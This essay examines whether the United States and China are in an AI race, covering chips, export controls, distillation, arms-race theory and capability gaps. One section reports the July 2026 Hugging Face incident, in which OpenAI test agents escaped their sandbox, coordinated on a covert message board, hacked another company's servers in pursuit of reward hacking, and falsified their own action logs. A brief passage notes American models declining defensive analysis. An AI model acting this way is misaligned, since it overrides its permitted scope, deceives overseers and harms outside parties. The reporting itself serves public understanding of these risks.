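# Whether the United States and China are in an AI race, and how to weigh competition against cooperation on safety

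## The technology, the two countries and the disputed argument

Companies in the United States and China lead the world in building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and people in both countries disagree about how their governments should handle the rivalry. President Donald Trump and his allies hold that the United States must stay ahead and should accept no limits that might slow it down. Others hold that AI has become dangerous enough that the two countries need common safety limits, even while they compete. The disagreement intensified in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked another company's servers.

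### Models, chips and copying

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) gives as examples Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, and Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, and describes China as slightly behind. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a task in many steps.

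Developers train a model by adjusting a huge set of numbers, its parameters or weights, on large amounts of data. That takes compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Developers also need chips after training, to answer users' requests and to run experiments with better algorithms. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the rivalry, argues that an advantage in chips compounds, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better models, which help to build their successors.

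Most of the best chips come from American companies and factories in allied countries. US export controls limit which AI chips and chip-making tools companies may sell to China, and which chips Chinese firms may use abroad. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that these rules hold back, so it has a commercial interest in the controls as well as a security argument for them.

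Two other routes to capability need fewer chips. One is to use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. Most American frontier models are closed, while Chinese companies have sought wide adoption by offering cheap open ones. In late 2025 the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Open release creates a safety risk because a user who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it.

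The other route is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Researchers treat it as a normal technique, and the dispute is over doing it without permission. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of drawing billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models in breach of the owners' terms. They added that the Chinese government probably knew. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation "groundless". If the agencies are right, some of China's progress comes from American models, and faster American progress would also give Chinese firms better models to copy.

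### Who decides

Private firms do most of the building in both countries, under two very different governments.

The United States has no federal law written for AI safety. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 lets companies choose whether the government reviews their new models, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The White House can still intervene forcefully. That same month, it feared that users could bypass the cybersecurity safeguards on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes how the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, a ban that lasted a couple of weeks. Garekar notes that officials had to rely on export-control law because they had nothing more suitable.

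According to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026), AI models in China must pass government safety and content reviews before release, though the rules do not cover later changes. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* describes a top-down Chinese industrial policy that has put AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

The two sides also mean different things by "AI safety". Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in unofficial US–China talks, reports that Chinese participants were mostly concerned with existing, practical matters: registering models with regulators, content rules, copyright and American chip restrictions. The Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot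 stop it. So a Chinese official who says China regulates AI more tightly and an American who says China neglects frontier risks may both be right.

### The Hugging Face incident

Loss of control was a fairly abstract worry until July 2026. Early that month, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent must exploit a known weakness in software to retrieve a hidden string of data, the "flag", as proof of success. OpenAI reduced the safeguards for these tests but intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Some of the exercises may have had no solution. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of its models.

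Agents stuck on such tasks found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents had been doing this during training since May. One OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity, but the people who handled a server outage in early July did not understand what it meant. They rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and a way onto the internet.

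On 10 July one agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. A day later agents were running commands on its servers. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. The agents had meanwhile returned to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face, and the company disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

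The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agent runs, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

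The agents went into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the program that would grade them. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercises. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grading program would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score. Researchers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

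Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their assignment; one called it "arguably unauthorized". Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than nine in ten joined anyway. METR concluded that they did so partly out of a general inclination to help their peers. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs but give the rest useful information. Others built a tool for falsifying the record of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained such falsified entries. As far as the investigators could see, these were all small tests, though a more thorough forgery would have been harder to spot.

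There is strong evidence of what happened but weaker evidence of how likely it is to happen again. OpenAI and METR agreed on the questions in advance, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and they had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. Their investigation did not cover whether the episode was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

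The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Both governments still have reason to care, because no human directed it, it crossed from one company's systems into another's, and a national border would not have stopped it. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If so, neither government can remove the danger by policing only its own country's companies. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, argues that Chinese agents pose similar risks and that the two countries should open direct channels for companies and researchers to share safety information.

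During the clean-up, Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, because leading American models could not tell a defender from an attacker and declined the work, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). Chinese state media played up the episode, but Beijing was also concerned about AI's risks. In a speech that month, quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control". By September, days before Trump and Xi met in Washington, the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of serious AI incidents.

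### The argument for staying ahead

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons to slow down, the incident and AI's growing part in building its own successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, as badly aligned as this one, might take over the entire internet. METR's investigation did not test this forecast. Amodei proposed pacing, or deliberately slowing gains in capability, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. His plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by common standards among democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China, if somebody can check that they comply.

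Trump replied the next day. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters, as Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report. Behind that slogan stands a longer argument, which its supporters usually make in pieces. Written out, it has four premises:

1. A race between the United States and China is already on.
2. The race will go on whatever governments choose.
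3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger added by haste.
4. China would not keep safety limits, and nobody would catch its cheating in time.

The conclusion is that the United States should compete and not bind itself.

The argument's premises depend on one another. If there is a race that no government can stop, an American slowdown changes only who leads. If a Chinese lead is also worse than the accidents that haste might cause, slowing down alone is a mistake. Both countries could still slow down together, unless the fourth premise holds. The fourth premise is that China cannot be trusted to keep an agreement and that the United States could not detect cheating early enough to respond. Both parts are needed, because the United States could safely sign an agreement with a government it distrusts if it could detect cheating in time.

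The White House, members of Congress and companies that sell to the government all make versions of the argument. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. Alex Karp of the software firm Palantir and Alexandr Wang, then of the data company Scale AI, pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to meet the Chinese threat while their firms were winning large defence contracts, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Their commercial interest does not make the argument false. Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, can accept the third premise more easily than most because they regard the dangers of AI as overblown, and if haste adds little risk, almost any Chinese lead is worse than that risk.

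Anthropic is harder to classify. It wants tighter export controls and an American lead of 12 to 24 months in model capability, and Amodei writes that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". But Anthropic warns that a close contest would push firms in both countries to release models with less testing, and it dislikes the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line. Amodei accepts most of the argument for staying ahead but still wants limits that bind the United States, as long as others can verify them.

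Critics dispute different parts of the argument. The Stimson Center essay holds that Washington is running the wrong race because national power will depend more on using AI across the economy than on having the best model. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, argues that the case for competition rests on assertion rather than fact. MIRI, an American research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, has collected Chinese statements in favour of global coordination going back to 2017. Those statements count against the claim that Beijing will not talk, but they are much weaker evidence that it would comply with an agreement.

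Chinese writers make a similar argument about the United States. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, observes that three successive US administrations have treated China as the main competitor in AI, which suggests that the pressure will outlast any one president. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that American firms "all want others to slow down while they keep running". The article appeared in the state-run Global Times, so it reflects the official line as much as independent opinion. Geopolitechs reports more specific doubts from Chinese analysts, who fear that Congress or a later president would undo any deal, that joint inspections of models would be used for spying, and that Washington proposes guardrails when its lead is small and turns to pressure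 when its lead is large. They mostly conclude that China should be wary of limits designed in Washington, and some would rather work through the United Nations.

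## What counts as a race

The first premise of the argument for staying ahead is that a race is already under way. Checking it requires a definition of "race". Politicians and journalists use the word for an arms race, a race to develop a technology, ordinary competition between companies, and a contest for prestige. These contests end in different ways and call for different policies.

### Arms races and other contests

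In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) defined an arms race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions with conflicting purposes or mutual fears. A build-up alone does not qualify, so Huntington excluded the United States' naval expansion in the 1880s and 1890s, which it apparently undertook without regard to what any other power was doing.

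In Huntington's account, each side in a race sets its target relative to the other's. A state with an absolute goal, such as enough cruisers to police an empire, can stop when it has them, but a state that wants more battleships than its neighbour may have to keep building for as long as the neighbour does. The American lead that Anthropic wants is a relative goal, while a plan to put AI into every hospital is an absolute one. Huntington warned that governments often describe their goals as absolute to hide that they want superiority, so official statements are fairly weak evidence of their aims.

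In *The Arms Race Phenomenon* (1971), the strategist Colin Gray pointed out that the parties to an arms race need not be states. The Ulster Volunteers and the Irish Volunteers, for example, armed against each other between 1910 and 1914. Gray also made speed part of the definition. The parties see each other as adversaries, rapidly build up or improve their weapons, and watch each other as they do it.

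He later lost faith in the idea. In *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982) he suggested that "arms race" might be mainly a metaphor, and he eventually concluded that nobody could define the term usefully, according to *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023). That paper says officials should stop using the term. It argues that every military replaces old weapons with better ones, and that scholars have never agreed where that ends and racing begins. The paper was defending possible additions to the American nuclear arsenal, but its objection is still a good one. A usable definition has to distinguish a race from ordinary modernisation.

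In a technology race, rivals speed up work on a technology because each fears the other will get there first. The technology may have military uses, but it need not be a weapon. Companies also watch one another and hurry, but their stakes are different. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, describes AI innovation as driven by profit, with revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success. A firm that comes second can still do well financially, but a government in a technology race worries about what the other country will do with the technology.

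Competing for prestige is another kind of contest. Around 1900 Chile and Argentina each bought warships mainly to be seen as the leading republic in South America, according to *Rulers, Guns, and Money*, a history of the arms trade, and they could settle quickly because neither had a vital interest at stake. Huntington still included them in his list of thirteen arms races, so a contest for prestige can also be an arms race. The AI equivalent would be a government that wanted its country's models to top the benchmark tables for the prestige alone.

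### Scharre's case against the label

Paul Scharre made the best-known argument that AI competition is not an arms race in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. He then applied the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two comparable rivals, caused by their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10%, sometimes 20% to 25%.

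Scharre accepted that the United States and China were arguably comparable rivals, but he thought the spending far too small to count as a race. One estimate put American military research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. Wallace's test concerns growth rather than share, but the figure still supports Scharre's view. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in a year, that would have added only 0.7 percentage points to the growth of its whole budget. To lift total growth from 5% to 10%, AI spending would have had to rise to about eight times its previous level.

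A figure for 2020 cannot settle the question for 2026. Scharre's other point, that AI is not a weapon, has also become harder to defend. The agents in the Hugging Face incident came from a commercial developer, and a state could use the same hacking ability against an enemy. Money that a private firm spends on a better model may therefore buy military power without appearing in a defence budget, so Wallace's test would not count it. Counting all private spending would also be wrong, because most of it is meant to win customers.

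Some official bodies do talk in terms of a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent humans (cited in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The recommendation alone doesn't show that the government adopted such a programme. As late as August 2026, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) left open whether the military competition was a real arms race or ordinary modernisation. "Technology race" is the safer label to test, and even Scharre allowed that countries might well be in one.

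### Richardson's equations

A technology race has no spending threshold like Wallace's, so the evidence has to come from how the two sides affect each other. The standard model of that is the work of Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them as:

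dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the first and second countries' levels of arms, and t is time. The terms dx/dt and dy/dt are the speeds at which those levels change. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how strongly cost and fatigue slow each country's own build-up, an effect that grows with its arsenal. The terms g and h stand for grievance. *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability* (Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova, 2025) explains that grievance is ill will that would persist even if neither side had any arms, and that a negative value means goodwill.

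The build-up stops when both speeds are zero, that is, when ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Solving these two equations gives the resting levels:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

If both sides hold a grievance, the numerator of each fraction is positive, so a resting point with positive quantities of arms exists only if ab is greater than kl.

To see why, suppose the first country adds one unit of arms. The second country's preferred level rises by l/b, and in response the first country wants a further kl/ab. If ab is greater than kl, each round of increases is smaller than the last and the build-up levels off. If ab is less than kl, each round is larger and the build-up grows without limit.

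If a = b = 2, k = l = 1 and g = h = 1, the formula gives (2 + 1) / (4 − 1) = 1, so both sides settle at 1. If fear triples, so that k = l = 3, the formula gives −1. No country can own a negative quantity of arms, so there is no stopping point. If both sides start with no arms, after three units of time each has 0.95 in the first case and about 19 in the second.

Even in the calm case, the rivalry doubles the first country's arsenal without giving it any advantage. With no rival to react to (k = 0), that country would have stopped at g/a, or 0.5.

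Richardson did not think governments had to behave this way. He said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He found some support in the rapid growth of military spending before the First World War, but Smith reports that later statistical work has found only limited evidence of stable reactions of this kind. India and Pakistan fitted the model better than most pairs until about the time they openly became nuclear powers. The model can also behave quite differently when countries take time to react. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026), delays can produce repeating cycles of arming, fatigue and renewed fear.

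Smith also points out that arsenals can grow just as fast for purely domestic reasons, so a steep rise does not prove that two countries are reacting to each other. This problem is worse for AI because chips, unlike battleships, can earn money. A firm whose model sells well can use the revenue to pay for the next one, so expense does less to limit growth. Chinese and American computing power could therefore both grow rapidly even if neither country were reacting to the other.

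### Four tests

The definitions and the equations together suggest four tests. Two sides are in a race if:

1. each sees the other as a rival for the same goal;
2. each reacts to the other's moves;
3. each goes faster than it would alone;
4. each gives up something it values, such as safety, to do so.

The first test comes from Huntington's point about relative goals. The second is whether k and l are above zero. The third is separate because a country can react without speeding up, for instance by copying its rival's methods or by giving up. This third test corresponds to the gap between 0.5 and 1 in the worked example. It is the hardest to apply because nobody can observe how fast a country would have gone without its rival.

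Sacrifices are often visible in public, which makes the fourth test more practical. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes American politicians of both parties who believe the country must not lose to China and therefore resist rules that might slow its companies. But a politician who already disliked the rules gives up nothing he values by resisting them. Haste can also have causes other than a rival. Scharre recounts how the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, were under pressure to meet a funding deadline and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

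### Two hard cases

Suppose the leaders of one country, Northland, believe that another, Southland, is about to build a superhuman AI, so they double their computing power every year and cancel safety checks to save time. Southland is following a ten-year plan to put AI into its hospitals, and would follow the same plan if Northland did not exist. Northland is racing, but the two countries are not in a race with each other, because Southland fails all four tests.

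In Richardson's terms, l is zero, so kl is also zero and the build-up must settle, however strongly Northland reacts. With k = 3 and the other numbers as before, Southland stops at 0.5 and Northland at 1.25. Northland could slow down without any agreement, since Southland would not speed up to take advantage. But if Southland's leaders notice the build-up and begin to react just as strongly, l also rises to 3 and the build-up has no stopping point.

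Gray would have rejected this verdict. In 1982 he insisted that there was an arms race even if America had "chosen only to jog while the Soviet Union has been running", and he worried about America's slower pace. Costlow and his co-authors quote Harold Brown, a US defence secretary of the time, on the Soviet Union: "When we build, they build. When we cut, they build." A country that builds regardless of what its rival does fails the second test. Its rival's restraint will not slow it down, and it can still be dangerous even if the contest is not called a race.

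In the other case, the governments do nothing, but one firm in Northland and one in Southland are competing to build the best model. Each releases its models earlier when the other does, and shortens its testing to do so. The firms pass all four tests and the governments fail them, so this is a technology race between companies in different countries, not a race between Northland and Southland.

If each AI firm's closest competitor were in its own country, either government could slow its firms with a rule that bound them all, and no firm would lose ground to its closest competitor. When the closest competitor is abroad, both governments have to act. The contest becomes one between countries once both governments start intervening because they fear each other, perhaps by waiving safety rules or cutting off the other side's supply of chips.

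### Does a race need a finish line?

None of the four tests includes a finish line. Smith repeats a historian's remark that athletic races have clear start and finish lines and arms races do not. But Huntington thought that arms races end in war, in an agreement, or when one side gives up. Believing in a finish line still affects how hard people compete. Losing a month matters little if second place is worth nearly as much as first, but it might mean losing everything if the winner takes everything for good.

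The usual candidate for a finish line in AI is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Some writers think the first country to build it could dominate the world, because AI that improves its own successors might widen a small lead faster than any rival could close it. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously and note that at most one side could win such a race. They also report doubts about how decisive the win would be, because a weaker state might find countermeasures or use spies to steal the technology.

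AGI makes a poor finish line because experts disagree about what counts as reaching it. Some say it has already arrived, yet the competition continues. Most other goals have no finish line. In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) asks what a country should be trying to lead in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories and hospitals, and a lead in models can disappear with the next release.

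Even superintelligence would be a finish line only if the country that built it could control it. Rendall and colleagues think the country might be unable to, in which case the first country to build it would be no better off than the second.

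## Whether the United States and China are racing now

The United States and China are plainly competing over chips and over whose AI the rest of the world will use. It is much less certain that the two governments are racing to build general or superhuman AI. Washington talks constantly of a race but is divided about that goal, and Beijing has never clearly adopted it. But several Chinese companies have, and they have some of the world's best models.

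### What each government wants

The United States has made rivalry official policy. In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan. Asia Times quotes the opening line, which puts the country "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan contains more than 90 federal actions under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). Democrats use similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a May 2025 Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

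Dominance is a relative goal in Huntington's sense, but American officials disagree about what the country should dominate. Senior advisers to President Joe Biden restricted China's chip supply partly because they feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Several Trump officials reject that premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. David Sacks, then in charge of White House AI policy, defined winning in terms of market share, saying it means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

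China's main AI policy, AI Plus, was issued in August 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet. It aims for adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, targets China could meet whatever the United States did. Transformer notes that the policy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic decline. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, but only to say that China will explore its "development paths". Even that mention is ambiguous, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

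The Chinese government's actions mostly fit these documents. A serious state-led attempt to build AGI would have to concentrate the country's scarce chips in a few places, and the government has made no concerted effort to do this. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as intent on spreading AI through every level of the economy in forms they can monitor and steer.

China has relative goals too. In 2017 the State Council announced that the country would become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing a race date from that plan. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China should mobilise the whole nation to become self-reliant in advanced chips and basic software. The two governments' goals overlap on chips and, broadly, on world leadership, but the documents don't show that both are aiming for AGI.

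### The "most dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the reasoning behind this view. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but the strong version of the race story circulates almost entirely in the West. Many people who promote it benefit from it through investments or looser rules. On this account, the race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

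Some evidence suggests that companies have exaggerated the race. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries more that claims of a race could become true if China comes to believe that the United States is racing and starts to race in response.

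Other writers agree with much of this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, do not think a race to AGI is under way, though they find that American rhetoric has shifted towards one. An essay in The Wire China calls the race story "powerful, yet misleading". But the critics are a fairly small group. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are also Rendall's two co-authors, and the Transformer article is based on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote.

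The best evidence against him comes from Chinese companies. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, so the ambition is not only American. In September 2025, Alibaba's Eddie Wu called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. His company had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

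Chinese officials have also begun to treat AI as a strategic asset. *The three main doctrines* cites a Reuters report that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, and the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan of investment. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, calls Moonshot's Kimi K3 a member of the "China team". But a government might also protect engineers, finance companies and promote products in an industry such as electric cars, so these actions do not by themselves show that China is in an AI race.

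Sceptics reply that Chinese companies spend too little to be serious about AGI. Zhipu raised around $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese scientists also have more varied ideas about how to reach AGI, and several prominent ones believe it will need a body that can act on the physical world. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", and attributes this to government policy and constraints on the industry.

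Those constraints make low spending hard to interpret. A company may spend little because it doesn't want AGI or because it can't buy the chips for it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would make little sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scaling up compute. If she is right, China's restraint is partly due to these shortages and could change if its labs got more chips.

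Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is therefore better supported for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies. There is little public evidence that Beijing has organised a rush to build superintelligence. But secret programmes would leave little public evidence, and Rendall and colleagues judge only what China says and does in public.

### Moves and countermoves

It is much easier to show that the two sides react to each other. In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Nvidia designed weaker chips that fell below the limits, and officials then lowered the limits. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by the technology analyst Paul Triolo in the Cairo Review, traces several such rounds, each covering more chips, tools or Chinese companies.

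China has responded by restricting materials that American industry needs. On 2 December 2024 Washington tightened its chip rules, and the next day Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. In April 2025 the United States blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. According to Triolo, China's retaliation had extended to rare earths by May, although it was also a response to American tariffs.

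Washington then changed direction and let H20 sales resume in the summer of 2025. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Sacks had argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own. Rendall and colleagues see the H200 decision as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. But Sacks may still have been trying to win a race to sell technology, rather than one to reach AGI first.

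Chinese companies ordered few H200s, as Beijing was urging them to prefer domestic chips. This suggests that Beijing cared more about independence from American suppliers than about reaching AGI quickly, since a government in a hurry would have bought every good chip it could get. Beijing was still reacting to the United States, because Washington had cut off supplies before and China could expect it to do so again.

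*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that strong new Chinese models increased the pressure on Washington in the summer of 2026. On 8 September, the US security agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models. *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (Santage, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the international name of Zhipu. The agencies alleged that the campaigns had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The firms supposedly used ordinary developer access, premium subscriptions bought in bulk and grey-market services that pass requests on to the American companies. Some requests were meant to extract step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model.

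China's commerce ministry rejected the charge the next day. It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of trying to monopolise computing power. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese firms on this pretext.

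Anthropic separately blamed seven Chinese labs for campaigns against its Claude models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither this disclosure nor the U.S. agencies' accusation measures how much China's wider AI industry depends on distillation. If it depends heavily on distillation, Chinese companies are reacting very directly to American ones.

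The United States tightened its chip rules again in November. The existing controls covered the shipment of chips to China, but a Chinese firm could still rent the same chips in a data centre in, for example, Malaysia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to close that gap. Its press release is about access to "super intelligence" chips. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and its use here doesn't mean that the department has adopted superintelligence as a goal.

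The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre anywhere now needs a licence to use advanced American chips if it provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying American company. The rule also gives chip designers without US approval fewer ways to show that a chip falls outside the controls, which makes it harder for them to have advanced chips made in foreign factories.

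Most of these moves slow the rival down rather than speed up the country that makes them. Richardson's equations don't capture this well, because in his model each side can respond only by building more. Export controls reduce China's computing power in the short run and give it a stronger reason to develop its own chip industry in the long run.

### How far apart the models are

In 2026 newspapers reported both that China had almost caught up with the United States in AI and that it had fallen far behind, because the reports accurately described the results of different tests.

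Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, uses the LiveBench ranking of language models to estimate the gap between the two countries. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the firm's estimate had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year and fell to 9% in May and 6% in June, after Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped the ranking for agentic coding. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%.

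Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines results from many tests into one score. Two Chinese articles give its latest figures. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) is about Chinese models dropping out of the top ten. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) asks why American models have pulled ahead again.

Epoch AI, a research group, measures the gap in months. It combines many tests into one score, finds the date on which an American model first reached a given score, and counts the months until a Chinese model matched it.

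| Measure | Period | Gap between the best American and Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | about 3% |
| Artificial Analysis, old test | January 2026 | 4 points |
| Artificial Analysis, new test | around the end of October 2026 | 12 points |
| Artificial Analysis, new test | early December 2026 | 18 points (65 against 47) |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

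Part of the jump from 4 points to 12 at Artificial Analysis comes from a change of test, though nobody can say exactly how much. In late October the company replaced its test with a harder one. Questions kept private now make up 60% of the score, and complex tasks for agents make up 55%, with some overlap. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on the old test and, according to Qi Ruifeng, ranks twelfth on the new one.

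The gap's growth from 12 points to 18 is better evidence because the test stayed the same. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. That is a short period, though, and a single strong Chinese release could reverse some of the growth.

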